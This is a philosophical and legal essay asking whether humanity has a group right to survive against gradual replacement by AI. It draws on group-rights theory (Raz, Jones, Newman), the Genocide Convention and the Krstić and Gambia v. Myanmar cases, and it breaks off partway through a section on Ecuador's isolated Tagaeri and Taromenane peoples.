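# Do peoples' rights to survive give humanity a claim against replacement by AI?

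## The question, and what a group right is

In AI succession, artificial intelligence replaces humanity as the main bearer of civilisation. Some technologists would accept this even if it meant human extinction, and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York where a number of them met. A common reply is that every living person has a right to life, and that no successor, however impressive, could justify killing people to replace them.

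People who agree on little else about AI give this reply. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone who wants only to maximize total well-being over the long run has no reason in principle to prefer a human future to an AI one. It still treats extinction as a disaster for everyone alive when it happens. Opponents of a rush to superintelligence take a similar line in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They would like humanity to build minds that surpass it one day, but they object to killing everyone who stands in the way.

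Humanity could also be replaced without any killing. Suppose that over two centuries people have fewer and fewer children, each couple for its own reasons. AI systems take over the laboratories, then the firms and the courts, and finally the governments, because they do the work better and voters prefer them. The last human dies in comfort at ninety-six. Nobody has killed, forced or deceived anyone, so nobody has breached anyone's right to life. The people who would otherwise have been born also seem to have no complaint, since they never exist.

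One might conclude that nothing has gone wrong, or that the world has lost something of great value without anybody having been wronged. A third possibility is that the replacement wronged humanity itself, over and above anything it did to particular human beings. Lawyers and political philosophers already talk about peoples in roughly this way. A people is a group with a shared identity and history to which international law gives collective rights, though the law has no agreed definition. Under the two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966, all peoples have a right of self-determination, meaning a right to decide their own political status and development. The UN's 2007 declaration on indigenous peoples adds a right against the destruction of their cultures. If a people can have a claim of its own to go on existing, perhaps humanity can too, and such a claim might cover the case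 that the right to life leaves open.

### Rights, and rights of groups

A right has a holder, somebody who bears the matching duty, and a content. If Ana lends Ben fifty pounds, Ana holds the right, Ben bears the duty and the content is repayment. *The Nature of Rights*, a chapter of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom* (1988), gives the definition that much of the later work on group rights draws on. For Raz, someone has a right when he is the kind of being that can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of his well-being is reason enough to hold another person to a duty. That aspect of his well-being, his interest, justifies the right, which justifies the duty.

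On this definition, one can know that a right exists without knowing who must act on it. Raz's example is a child's right to education, which a person can affirm without having a view on whether the parents or the community must provide the schooling. So humanity could have a right to survive even if nobody could yet say exactly who owes what. Rights can also generate new duties as circumstances change. Raz thinks the old right to political participation now requires governments to publish their plans before they decide, because bureaucracies have become so complex. Similarly, a right to survive that people first asserted against conquerors might now create duties about AI.

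Under this definition, a duty to preserve a thing does not show that the thing has a right. Scientists may have a duty to save a rare plant because it is the only source of a medicine, but Raz denies that the plant has any right to their efforts, since its flourishing has no ultimate value and matters only for the sake of the patients. Apart from artificial persons such as corporations, he allows rights only to beings whose own well-being has ultimate value. So even a conclusive argument that humanity ought to continue, for the sake of art, knowledge or the universe at large, would not show that anybody owes this *to* humanity.

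Raz holds an interest theory of rights. Its main rival, the choice theory, holds that having a right means controlling someone else's duty, so only beings capable of choosing can have rights. Some choice theorists accept group rights, but only for organised groups with a procedure for making collective decisions. Humanity has no such procedure (the United Nations is an organisation of states), so on that theory it probably could not have a right against replacement. The interest theory allows a much wider range of groups to have rights, and the rest of the argument relies on it.

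A group right is a right that a group holds as a group, rather than one that its members hold individually. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, the political philosopher Peter Jones distinguishes group rights from two kinds of individual right that resemble them. The first is a right that a person has because she belongs to a group. A student may use the university library because she is a member of the university, but the right is hers, and a librarian who turns her away wrongs her and not the university. The second is a right that a state gives only to the members of a minority, such as a right to fish in certain waters that each member may exercise alone. A minority's right to govern itself, by contrast, is a group right. Human rights are in a sense the rights of one group, since they belong to human beings and (on the usual view) not to animals, but most of them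 are rights of individuals. Their existence therefore does not settle whether humanity has any rights as a group.

A group right can secure goods that no individual could plausibly claim alone. A musician may have a right to take part in an orchestra, but a right that the orchestra should play seems to belong to the players together. Jones offers a political example. If only one citizen had a right that his nation should govern itself, everybody else would have to live in a self-governing nation because he was entitled to it, and he would have a power over their lives that they did not have over his. Most people would find that inequality unacceptable, which is largely why self-determination looks like a right of the whole nation.

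### "Their" right or "its" right

Philosophers who accept group rights disagree about who holds them. On what Jones calls the corporate conception, the group itself holds the right and has a moral standing of its own. On the collective conception, only the members hold the right, which they hold jointly and which rests on interests they share. These terms are not standard, and many defenders of the corporate view call the rights they defend "collective".

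Raz gave the collective conception its most influential form. In the same book he sets three conditions for a collective right, which an invented case illustrates. Four hundred people in a mountain village speak a language that nobody else speaks, and the regional government intends to close the only school that teaches in it.

Raz first requires that the interests of human beings justify the duty. The villagers want to talk with their neighbours and grandparents in the language they know best, and to bring up children who can do the same. Second, people must have these interests as members of the group, in a good that is public within the group. A living language is such a good, since every villager can use it and nobody uses it up. Third, no single member's interest can be enough to justify the duty. This condition seems to be met too, since a government hardly has to run a school for one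 speaker, however attached she is to her mother tongue. If four hundred such interests together are enough, the villagers have a right that none of them has separately.

On the corporate conception, the village community can itself fare well or badly. The legal theorist Dwight Newman holds that a community's interests lie in whatever makes its life go better as a community, and that these interests generate rights when they are weighty enough to put others under a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account as the most developed of its kind. A community's interests can differ from what its members want for themselves. Jones gives the example of a football club, whose interest in winning may require it to drop a player who would much rather stay. In the village, the community could still have an interest in its language even if most of the four hundred members had stopped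 caring about it.

The two conceptions lead to different conclusions if the villagers all decide, freely and on good information, that their children will do better in the majority language. On the collective conception, the right no longer has a basis, because the shared interest behind it is gone. On the corporate conception, the community may still have a claim that the language continue, and its own members may now be the ones threatening the language. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, especially value individualists, who hold that groups matter only for what they do for individual people.

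The collective conception also has difficulties, which become more serious when survival is at stake. On Raz's account, the number of people in a group affects both whether a right exists and how much it weighs. Four hundred speakers may justify a school where forty would not. The villagers' right would then be weakest when their language was closest to disappearing. Each remaining speaker may have more to lose, but it is not obvious that this makes up for the smaller number of speakers. In the story of humanity's gradual replacement, the last ten thousand people would, by this reasoning, hold a much weaker right than the eight billion alive today.

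A related problem is that if the holders of the right are simply the present villagers, the holder changes with every birth and death. Jones accepts this point, which he takes from Newman, but thinks it may make little practical difference as long as the members' interests remain reasonably continuous. That seems a fair answer for a language school. It is less satisfying for a right to survive, because there may be no later members to take over the interest. A collective right that humanity continue would have to rest on an interest that people now alive have in what happens after they die. They may well have one, but the right would be only as strong as that interest. A corporate right would not depend on the living in this way.

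On the collective conception, humanity qualifies as a holder of a group right very easily, perhaps too easily. Jones imagines the pedestrians of a city with dangerous traffic. None of them alone could oblige the authorities to build a network of walkways, but all of them together might. They need no common culture or organisation, only a common interest in being safe from traffic. Raz's wording seems to require more, since his conditions refer to interests that people have as members of a group, but Jones doubts that this extra requirement is necessary. Adina Preda (2013) observes in *Group Rights and Shared Interests* that the approach treats everything from stamp collectors to nations as mere collections of individuals with a common interest. If pedestrians can hold a collective right, eight billion people with a shared interest in a human future are at least candidates.

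The corporate conception requires much more. Its defenders usually hold that a group must have enough unity to remain the same group while its members come and go. The philosopher Peter French contrasts business corporations, which have offices, rules and decision procedures, with mere aggregates such as the people waiting at a bus stop. Nations lie somewhere between the two. People spoke of the Poles as one nation through long periods when they had no state, so formal organisation cannot be the only test. Humanity outlasts its individual members, but it has no decision procedure. Some theorists also require strong solidarity and a sense among the members that they are bound to one another, and it is doubtful whether humanity has these.

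### Members, group and character

The claim that a people should survive is ambiguous, because it could refer to at least three things: the members, the group, or the group's character, meaning its language, customs or way of life. The village shows how some of these can survive when others don't.

A landslide might make the valley uninhabitable and scatter all four hundred people among a dozen cities. All the members would survive, but in time the group would not. Or the villagers might stay, keep their council and festivals, and still think of themselves as one community, but find after two generations that everyone speaks the majority language. The group would have survived but lost part of its character. What they have lost is usually called cultural survival, the continuation of a group's language or way of life across generations. A group's character can also partly outlast the group.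 A linguist might record the language before the last speaker dies, and enthusiasts on another continent might learn it well enough to write poems in it. A group also ordinarily outlives each of its members, as the village of 2026 has outlived everyone who lived there in 1850.

Talk of human survival is ambiguous in the same way. The members are the people alive at a given time. The group is something like the human line, continued by descent. The character is harder to define, but it would include whatever people mean when they say that human values or culture should go on. In the gradual replacement described above, every member lives out a natural life, so only the group and its character are at stake. Some defenders of succession would say that the character would survive. A researcher at a large AI company told Vox's reporter that he could accept the disappearance of humans because AI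 systems learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Even if he is right, his claim is only about character, so it gives no reassurance to someone who thinks the group should survive, just as the foreign poets would not comfort the villagers.

### Five questions for the cases

Real disputes over the survival of peoples and communities usually mix these matters. Five questions help separate them and show how much of each case would apply to humanity.

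1. Who holds the claim? The answer may be the members jointly or the group as an entity. It may also turn out that individual rights do all the work and that talk of the group's right is only a convenient summary of them.

2. What must survive? A claim that protects people's lives may do nothing for their language, and a claim to territory or to a seat at the United Nations may do nothing for either. A precedent for protecting members is of little use against a replacement in which no member comes to harm.

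3. Against whom does the claim run? Some rights hold against everyone, as Raz notes, and others only against particular people, like a child's right to support from its parents. The rights of peoples mostly run against outsiders. Denise Réaume, who has written on the rights of linguistic minorities, would have the majority leave a minority's language alone and perhaps help to sustain it, but she would not let the minority force its own reluctant members to speak it. Humanity is awkward here because the people who build AI systems, and those who might choose to hand power to them, are all members. If the claim can run only against outsiders, it may have no one to bind except the AI systems themselves.

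4. Who may waive it? To waive a right is to release others from the duty, as someone who has received a promise can let the promiser off. With one holder this is simple. With four hundred it is unclear whether a majority can waive the right for everybody, or whether a single villager's refusal is enough to keep it in force. And if the right belongs to a community that spans generations, the people who happen to be alive may have no authority to give it up.

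5. What can outweigh it? Raz denies that rights automatically override other considerations that rest on people's interests. He also distinguishes a right that loses on some occasions from a would-be right that opposing reasons defeat altogether. Freedom of expression gives way to the law of libel and is still a right. The most that humanity could reasonably hope for is probably a pro tanto claim, one that has real weight but can be outweighed, and nothing in the idea of a right guarantees that the weight would be large.

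The last of these questions would be much easier if AI systems could not matter morally. Replacing people with machines that feel nothing and have no interests would amount to extinction, even if the machines kept good records of us, and few would need a theory of group rights to object to it. We can assume, for the sake of argument, that AI successors could matter morally, perhaps as much as human beings do. Their interests would then count along with everyone else's. Successors that already exist may have a strong interest in continuing, and humanity's claim would have to compete with it. If they have not been built yet, they have no interests to weigh against humanity's claim, although those who count the good of possible future lives would say that the loss of their happiness still matters.

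## The Genocide Convention and the right of groups to exist

The prohibition of genocide is the closest international law comes to recognising a group's claim to survive. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who fled Poland in 1939 and lost forty-nine relatives in the Holocaust, coined the word "genocide" in his book *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), combining the Greek *genos*, a people or tribe, with a Latin ending for killing. O'Brien's *Reading Lemkin Today* quotes his definition of genocide as a coordinated plan aimed at the "destruction of essential foundations of the life of national groups", with the purpose of annihilating the groups themselves.

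Lemkin's evidence of genocide consisted largely of Nazi decrees, though most people now associate the word with mass killing. He had taken suitcases of these decrees to the United States, and he sorted them by the part of a people's life they attacked. The occupiers annexed land and brought in settlers. They went after the educated classes, burned books, destroyed archives and museums, and wrecked local economies until people had to spend their days looking for bread. As O'Brien points out, Lemkin discusses physical harm only late in his chapter on genocide, and even there he starts with racially graded food rations and disease in the overcrowded ghettos before turning to mass killing.

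Lemkin thought that all these measures had a single target, which he called a people's "national pattern". *Rethinking the Protected Object of Genocide* (Minakov, 2026) explains this as the language, memory, religion, law and everyday habits through which a group continues from one generation to the next. An occupier might attack it physically by killing people, biologically by preventing births, or culturally by suppressing a language or closing religious institutions. Lemkin saw these as aspects of one process with two phases, in which the oppressor destroys the victims' national pattern and then imposes its own. His view was roughly that destroying enough of a group's character destroys the group, so a people could perish while all its members stayed alive.

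### A right of existence

The UN General Assembly took up Lemkin's word in December 1946. Its resolution *The Crime of Genocide* (96(I)) called genocide "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups" and compared it with homicide, which denies individual human beings the right to live.

The comparison suggests a group right in the full sense. Each person has a right to live, the group has a right to exist, and somebody who wipes out a people violates both. But the same sentence of the resolution also gives other reasons for condemning genocide, including humanity's great loss of the group's cultural contributions. On that reasoning, a people is like Raz's rare plant, worth saving only for the sake of others, and a people whose culture interested nobody else would have less protection. Only the phrase about a right of existence makes survival something owed to the group.

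Two years later, the UN General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention in *Prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide* (1948). The treaty's preamble cites resolution 96(I) and keeps the point about humanity's losses, but omits the phrase about a right of existence. The articles do not mention such a right either. They require states to prevent and punish genocide as a crime. This duty does not by itself establish a right of existence, so one has to infer the right from elsewhere.

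In 1951 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, gave some support to the inference in an advisory opinion on the Convention. The judges repeated the resolution's words about the right of existence and said that one object of the Convention was to safeguard the existence of certain human groups. Lawyers therefore have a respectable basis for speaking of a group's right to exist, though it lies more in the Convention's history and purpose than in its text.

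### What Article II covers

Article II of the Convention contains the definition of genocide, and courts have argued over almost every phrase of it.

The Genocide Convention covers national, ethnical, racial and religious groups. The 1946 resolution had also mentioned political groups, but the delegates dropped them in 1948, so a government that murders every member of a political party commits other grave crimes but not genocide. People can join and leave religions as well as parties, so the common defence that the list covers groups people are born into is not very convincing. The listed categories can also be hard to apply. Minakov gives the example of the Tutsi, whom the UN's criminal tribunal for Rwanda classified as an ethnic group, although scholars dispute whether the line between Tutsi and Hutu was ethnic or a class distinction that colonial administrators had made more rigid. Humanity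 is not on the list, and it is unclear whether killing everybody would count as genocide on the ground that it would destroy every listed group.

Any of five acts can amount to genocide:

- killing members of the group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately inflicting conditions of life on the group that are calculated to destroy it physically;
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group;
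- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group.

The last two need not kill anyone. Suppose a government secretly sterilises every member of a small people but otherwise treats them well. They all live out their natural lives, and the people ends when the last of them dies. If the government wanted that outcome, it has committed genocide. So international law already recognises that someone can destroy a group without shortening anyone's life. The right to life could not deal with this feature of humanity's gradual replacement. The two cases differ because the government imposes the measure, while the couples in the replacement story decide for themselves not to have children. The cases would be much closer if somebody had brought about the low birth rate on purpose.

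Children whom a state hands over to another group may also live long and comfortable lives, but they grow up as members of a different people. Minakov notes that the removal of Ukrainian children to Russia fit the Convention's description of this act almost word for word, yet the warrants the International Criminal Court issued in March 2023 accused Russia's president and his commissioner for children's rights of war crimes rather than genocide. He attributes this to a flaw in the Convention. A simpler explanation is that a prosecutor who charges war crimes does not have to prove an intent to destroy the Ukrainians.

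That intent makes genocide hard to prove. The perpetrator must aim to destroy the group "in whole or in part", and merely foreseeing its destruction is not enough. A mining company that poisons the only valley where a people lives has not committed genocide if it was merely indifferent to what happened to them. But someone who kills members of a group with the required intent is guilty even if the group survives and recovers within a generation. The Convention therefore protects groups against deliberate attack but does not guarantee that they will continue. Most of the ways AI might replace humanity would involve carelessness or drift, with no intention to destroy anyone, so a rule modelled closely on Article II would not cover them.

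The definition ends with the words "as such", which Venezuela proposed as a compromise between delegations that wanted the treaty to list the perpetrators' motives and those that wanted it to leave motive out. On the usual reading, the perpetrator must attack the group itself, choosing victims because they belong to it. A gang that murders the inhabitants of a village for their land, and would have murdered whoever lived there, is not attacking a group as such. The phrase seems to support the corporate conception, but it is also compatible with the collective conception if "the group" means the members together.

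The Convention applies to rulers, officials and private individuals, and its text does not require the perpetrator to come from outside the group. The question of whether a group can commit genocide against itself came up in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of well over a million people in the 1970s, most of them from the same Khmer majority as their rulers. In 2018 the tribunal for those crimes convicted surviving leaders of genocide against the Vietnamese and Cham minorities, and of crimes against humanity for much of what they had done to other Cambodians. The question therefore remains rather theoretical, but it would matter a good deal for humanity, since everyone who builds AI systems belongs to the group that those systems might replace.

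Unlike most rights, the protection against genocide has no exceptions. Nobody may commit genocide to win a war or to serve a larger good. That makes the protection much stronger than a pro tanto claim, but states could probably agree to an absolute rule only because they had defined the crime so narrowly.

### Why cultural genocide was left out

Lemkin helped prepare the first draft of the treaty, which the UN Secretariat issued in June 1947. The draft still covered physical, biological and cultural genocide. A smaller committee narrowed the cultural part the following spring. On 25 October 1948 the General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, voted 25 to 16, with 4 abstentions, to remove the cultural part.

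Opponents of the clause argued that the idea was too vague for criminal law, that minority cultures needed a treaty of their own, and that the clause would weaken the condemnation of mass killing. The Danish delegate thought it showed no sense of proportion to deal with gas chambers and the closing of libraries in the same convention.

Minakov suspects the majority had other motives. Canada and the United States were running boarding schools that separated indigenous children from their families and languages, Australia was taking Aboriginal children away, South Africa was building apartheid, and France and Britain had empires to keep or dismantle. On his account, the clause would have criminalized the majority's own conduct, so the Convention's narrowness was more a political bargain than a conceptual improvement.

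This is probably a large part of the truth. But Minakov also lists the Soviet Union among the opponents, while according to the standard histories of the drafting, the Soviet delegation defended the clause, only a few years after Stalin had deported the Chechens and the Crimean Tatars. Evidently a state with a great deal to hide could still support it. The worry about vagueness also has some force, whoever raised it. Cultures change all the time, often under pressure, and a court would have to decide how much change amounts to destruction. It would have to decide, for example, whether a state commits an international crime by making every child attend school in the national language.

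The ban on transferring children stayed in the Convention because delegates could classify it as a biological matter. That classification fits poorly, because a girl whom the authorities take from her parents can still have children of her own, but she loses her membership of the people and her knowledge of its way of life. This part of Article II therefore makes most sense if a group is more than a population that reproduces itself.

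Most legal protection for cultural survival comes from outside the Genocide Convention. The main global rule is Article 27 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives individual members of minorities the right to enjoy their own culture together with other members. If they no longer want to, Article 27 does not give the group a separate claim to have the culture continue.

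### Srebrenica: how much of a group, and what kind of destruction

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the UN Security Council had declared a safe area. They put some 25,000 women, children and elderly people on buses and drove them out. Over the next few days they killed between 7,000 and 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. In 2001 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Radislav Krstić of genocide. He had taken command of the local army corps during the operation. In 2004 the appeal judges reduced his conviction to aiding and abetting genocide, but confirmed that a genocide had taken place.

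Krstić's lawyers made a serious argument that the prosecution was relying on a part of a part of the protected group. That group was the Bosnian Muslims, who numbered well over a million. Only about 40,000 of them were in Srebrenica, and the killers had picked out the men from among those 40,000.

The appeal judges answered that the part must be *substantial*, meaning significant enough that its destruction would affect the whole group. A court starts with the size of the part, but may also consider whether it is prominent within the group or essential to the group's survival, and how far the perpetrators' reach extended. Srebrenica stood between areas that the Bosnian Serb leaders wanted to join. The UN had also promised to protect it, so its fate would show all other Bosnian Muslims that they could not rely on such promises. For these reasons the judges accepted that the 40,000 were a substantial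 part of the group, though a small percentage of it.

The judges still had to explain how killing about a fifth of the 40,000 showed an intent to destroy all of them as a community. They relied on the consequences for families. The community was patriarchal, and because most of the dead were officially listed as missing, their wives could not remarry and have more children. Together with the expulsion of everyone else, this made it likely that the Muslim community of Srebrenica would die out.

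They reasoned this way because they interpreted the destruction of a group narrowly. According to both the trial and appeal judgments, the Convention prohibits only physical or biological destruction. Someone who attacks only the culture that gives a group its identity does not commit genocide, however thorough the attack. Attacks on mosques and houses can help prove that the killers meant to destroy the group physically, but they are not part of the crime.

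Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen disagreed in a partial dissent. He accepted that the perpetrator must commit one of the listed acts, which are mostly physical or biological, but he saw no reason to limit the *intent* in the same way. The Convention protects the group, and the bonds that hold it together are often intangible. If killers act to dissolve those bonds and succeed, the group no longer exists, and Shahabuddeen was not convinced that this is not genocide just because the group was not physically or biologically destroyed. He was not trying to revive cultural genocide, since on his view a state that only burned a people's books would not have committed a listed act and so would not be guilty of genocide.

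The wording of Article II gives Shahabuddeen some support. The word "physical" qualifies destruction only in the clause about conditions of life, not in the opening words, which describe the intent simply as one "to destroy" a group. Suppose a regime kills the two hundred elders of a people and disperses everyone else among distant cities, hoping that their grandchildren will no longer know what they were. Nearly everyone is alive and can have children. The majority would have great difficulty convicting the regime's leaders of genocide, because the population could still reproduce itself. Shahabuddeen could convict them, because he thinks an intent to destroy the group as a society is enough.

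### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The majority's reading prevailed for more than twenty years. At International Court of Justice hearings in January 2026 on Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, both sides still accepted that genocide requires an intent to destroy the group physically or biologically, according to Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* (2026).

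The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people with their own language and culture. In August 2017, after an armed Rohingya group attacked security posts, Myanmar's military began what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine State, where about 815,000 Rohingya lived. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, reports that the judges found the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. All or part of 392 villages were burned, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026).

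The Gambia, a West African state with no direct connection to these events, brought the case against Myanmar in 2019 as a party to the Convention. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026), decided on 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide. In 2007, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), it found only that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

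The majority found that Myanmar had killed Rohingya, caused them serious bodily and mental harm, and imposed measures intended to prevent births among them. It did not find it proven that Myanmar had imposed destructive conditions of life on them. The "substantial part" test was much easier to satisfy than in Krstić's case, because the number of people, 815,000, was enough by itself.

The judges seem to have moved some way towards Shahabuddeen's view of what destruction means. According to Aceris Law, they explained that destroying a group is not limited to killing, biologically destroying or even physically injuring its members, giving serious mental harm and the transfer of children as examples. They tied this explanation to the acts listed in Article II and did not accept that destroying cultural heritage alone is genocide. Any shift seems small. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic,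 in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), concludes that the judges did not interpret genocidal intent differently from before, though he sees "a bit of interpretative loosening".

The judges disagreed mainly about proof. Myanmar maintained that it had been fighting insurgents. When a court infers intent from a pattern of conduct, genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference, and the majority held that this test was met. It added that a state can pursue a military aim while also intending to destroy a group. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, the six dissenters accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could each reasonably explain the operations. They also accused the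 majority of keeping the strict test in name while relaxing it in practice. Milanovic thinks this description is partly accurate, but he regards the majority's approach as legitimate on the whole.

The remedies bear more directly on whether a group is owed anything. The judges ordered Myanmar to facilitate the safe return of the Rohingya, to restore what they had lost, and to pay compensation where that is impossible. *Reparation for the Rohingya* (Jane Hofbauer and Philipp Janig, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that the court had never before ordered reparation at the request of an uninjured state. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), such a state may claim reparation for the benefit of "the protected group and its individual members".

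That phrase makes the group a beneficiary alongside its members, which is about as close as the law has come to saying that a group is owed its existence. It doesn't settle whether the group would still be owed anything once every member had been fully compensated. The judges also refused The Gambia's request to order citizenship for all the Rohingya, so those who return may still be stateless in their own country. The judgment's practical value is hard to assess because the amount of compensation is undecided and Myanmar is due to report within two years.

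The case shows that a group can be owed a remedy without having a government or a procedure for making collective decisions. Rohingya activists sat in The Gambia's delegation, but the claim did not have to come from a body with authority over all Rohingya. This removes one obstacle for humanity, which has no such body either. But the Rohingya could rely on outsiders to bring and judge their case, and humanity could not.

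Scholars disagree about whether the law should now return further towards Lemkin. Minakov thinks it should. He proposes that courts treat the Convention as protecting a group's "form of life", an inherited and internally varied way of living together, and he believes they could do this through interpretation without amending the treaty. In his view, this would help with complaints that the crime is too narrow and that politicians abuse the word, as Russia did over the Donbas before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. O'Brien also favours a return to Lemkin's purposes and sees the court's recent cases as a step in that direction. By contrast, Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the new approach makes it hard to tell genocide apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that blurring the categories will not necessarily protect groups better. Minakov's proposal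 seems especially vulnerable to this criticism, because a form of life has even less definite boundaries than a population.

### What genocide adds to mass murder

Some lawyers doubted from the beginning that the law needed a separate crime to protect groups. Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor, held that the law should protect individual human beings, and that exterminating civilians was a crime against humanity whatever group they belonged to. He never explained why he rejected the idea of genocide, but O'Brien reports the view of Philippe Sands, who has written about Lauterpacht, that he feared it would reinforce the tribal feeling that leads to such massacres.

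In one hypothetical massacre, gunmen kill five thousand people picked at random from across a large country. In another, they kill all five thousand members of a small people with its own language and religion. The victims in both cases suffer equally and lose the same number of years. Many of us would still say that the destruction of the small people involves a further wrong, but it is hard to say what that wrong is and who suffers it.

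Claudia Card gave the best-known philosophical answer in *Genocide and Social Death* (2003). She took the term "social death" from the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who used it for the condition of slaves cut off from any recognised tie to their ancestors and descendants. Card argues that people's lives get much of their meaning from relationships with their contemporaries and across generations, which she calls social vitality. In her view, the special evil of genocide is that it destroys this vitality. A survivor may be healthy and free and yet have nobody left who speaks her language, keeps her holidays or remembers her parents. Her account explains why forced sterilisation and the removal of children belong in the definition of genocide. Card also regards "cultural genocide" as a largely redundant term, because every genocide involves social death.

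Her account has the most difficulty explaining the most complete genocides. If the gunmen kill all five thousand in their sleep, there are no survivors to live on in isolation, and no victim ever experiences the loss of her community. Card can reply that the dead are still worse off, since they have no descendants and nobody to mourn them in their own way. Most people accept that someone can be harmed without knowing it, as when a friend betrays him and he never finds out. But the further wrong then depends on what the victims cared about while they were alive, including what would happen after their deaths. The collective conception explains a right to survive in this way, without requiring the group to have interests of its own.

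Larry May is more sceptical. In *Genocide: A Normative Account* (2010) he defends a form of nominalism, on which only individuals are fully real and a group consists of individuals and the relations between them. He also questions whether the loss of a group is bad enough to explain why so many people regard genocide as the worst crime. This second doubt seems to me harder to answer than it first appears, because groups disappear quite often. The Etruscans gradually became Romans, and few would say this wronged anybody. If the end of a people is sometimes unobjectionable, the wrong of genocide may lie in how the people ends and what its members go through. May therefore looks for the harm mainly in what individuals lose, such as their status and identity, though elsewhere he treats humanity itself as a group that can be harmed.

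His doubts about whether groups are real matter less here. Soldiers could identify Rohingya villages, and the judges relied on the group's language, culture and institutions, on how its members saw themselves and on how Myanmar treated them. All this can be true of a group that consists only of people and their relations. The corporate conception also depends on the claim that such a group can fare well or badly in its own right.

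Value individualists can account for a large part of the difference between the two massacres. The killers of the small people chose their victims for belonging to it, which insults the victims as well as harming them. Relatives abroad lose their whole community at once, and other minorities have reason to be afraid. The dead also had hopes for their language and their grandchildren. It is not obvious that these harms to individuals leave any of the difference unexplained.

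The secret sterilisation programme is a better test than a massacre because it leaves fewer individual harms to count. In the ordinary version, most members wanted children and hoped that their community would go on, so individualists can easily explain what the government has taken from them. We can change the example so that every member had already decided against having children and was content for the people to end. The government still seriously wrongs them by sterilising them without consent. Anyone who thinks that it also wrongs the people as a whole must accept something like the corporate conception. Both versions would be genocide under Article II, since the offence depends on what the government intends and not on what its victims want, so the legal definition can't settle whether that further wrong exists.

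## Isolated peoples in Ecuador: survival beside a stronger society

The Genocide Convention protects groups against people who set out to destroy them. A people can also disappear because a stronger society that wishes them no harm wants their land or builds a road through it. Three international texts recognise rights that might cover such cases, but only one is a treaty.

### Texts that recognise a right to exist

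In July 1976 a group of jurists, politicians and activists met in Algiers at the invitation of the Italian politician Lelio Basso and adopted a Universal Declaration of the Rights of Peoples. Its first article reads "Every people has the right to existence", and later articles add rights to respect for a people's identity and to peaceful possession of its territory. The Algiers Declaration has no legal force because the group had no authority to make law.

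Five years later African governments put nearly the same words into a treaty, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Article 20 gives all peoples a right to existence and a right to self-determination. Every African Union member except Morocco has ratified the Charter, so it binds 54 states. But it does not define a people. Complaints under Article 20 have mostly been about independence or self-government, so there is little case law on what the right to existence requires.

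The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) is more specific. Article 7 gives indigenous individuals a right to life and separately gives indigenous peoples a collective right to live in freedom, peace and security as distinct peoples. Article 8 forbids forced assimilation and the destruction of their culture. It also tells states to prevent and redress any action that has the "aim or effect" of depriving these peoples of their integrity or their land. The word "effect" covers unintended harm, which makes this much broader than the law of genocide. A state would have to stop a mining company from poisoning a people's valley even if the company acted out of indifference. The declaration does not bind states by itself, but judges use it to interpret treaties that do.

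Ecuador's main obligations come from the American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty with no article on the existence of peoples. But a court applying the convention has issued one of the most detailed rulings anywhere on what a state owes to a people that a stronger society might overwhelm. The court based those duties mainly on the right to property.

### The Tagaeri and Taromenane

In *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane vs. Ecuador* (2024), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for the first time on peoples living in voluntary isolation. These peoples have no regular contact with the majority population and usually avoid all outsiders. The judges cite a 2019 survey that counted 66 such peoples in the Americas and another 119 whose existence was unconfirmed.

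The Tagaeri and Taromenane live in the Yasuní region of the western Amazon, where they hunt, fish and gather, moving with the seasons. They belong to the Waorani, whose name for themselves can be translated as "we, the true human beings". Their Kichwa-speaking neighbours called them *aucas*, meaning "savages". In the 1950s American missionaries began to gather Waorani families into a settlement that by one estimate covered about a twentieth of their ancestral land. A warrior named Tagae, after whom the Tagaeri are named, ignored the calls to move and hid in the forest with his brothers and their families. Outsiders know less about the Taromenane, whom the missionaries never identified, and there are probably other isolated groups nearby. Inside Climate News' *Landmark Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples’ Rights Strikes at Oil Industry* lists the Dugakaeri as one of these, and some Waorani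 elders count seven isolated groups.

Texaco found oil in commercial quantities north of Waorani territory in 1967. Ten years later a colonisation law treated forest without an official title as vacant land, and settlers followed the oil roads. In 1999 Ecuador declared part of the region an "intangible zone" for the isolated peoples, closed forever to extraction. Officials did not draw its boundaries until 2007, when they also set a buffer ten kilometres wide. The zone was later enlarged and now covers about 8,200 square kilometres. Illegal loggers kept entering, and in 2008 an isolated family killed one of them inside the zone.

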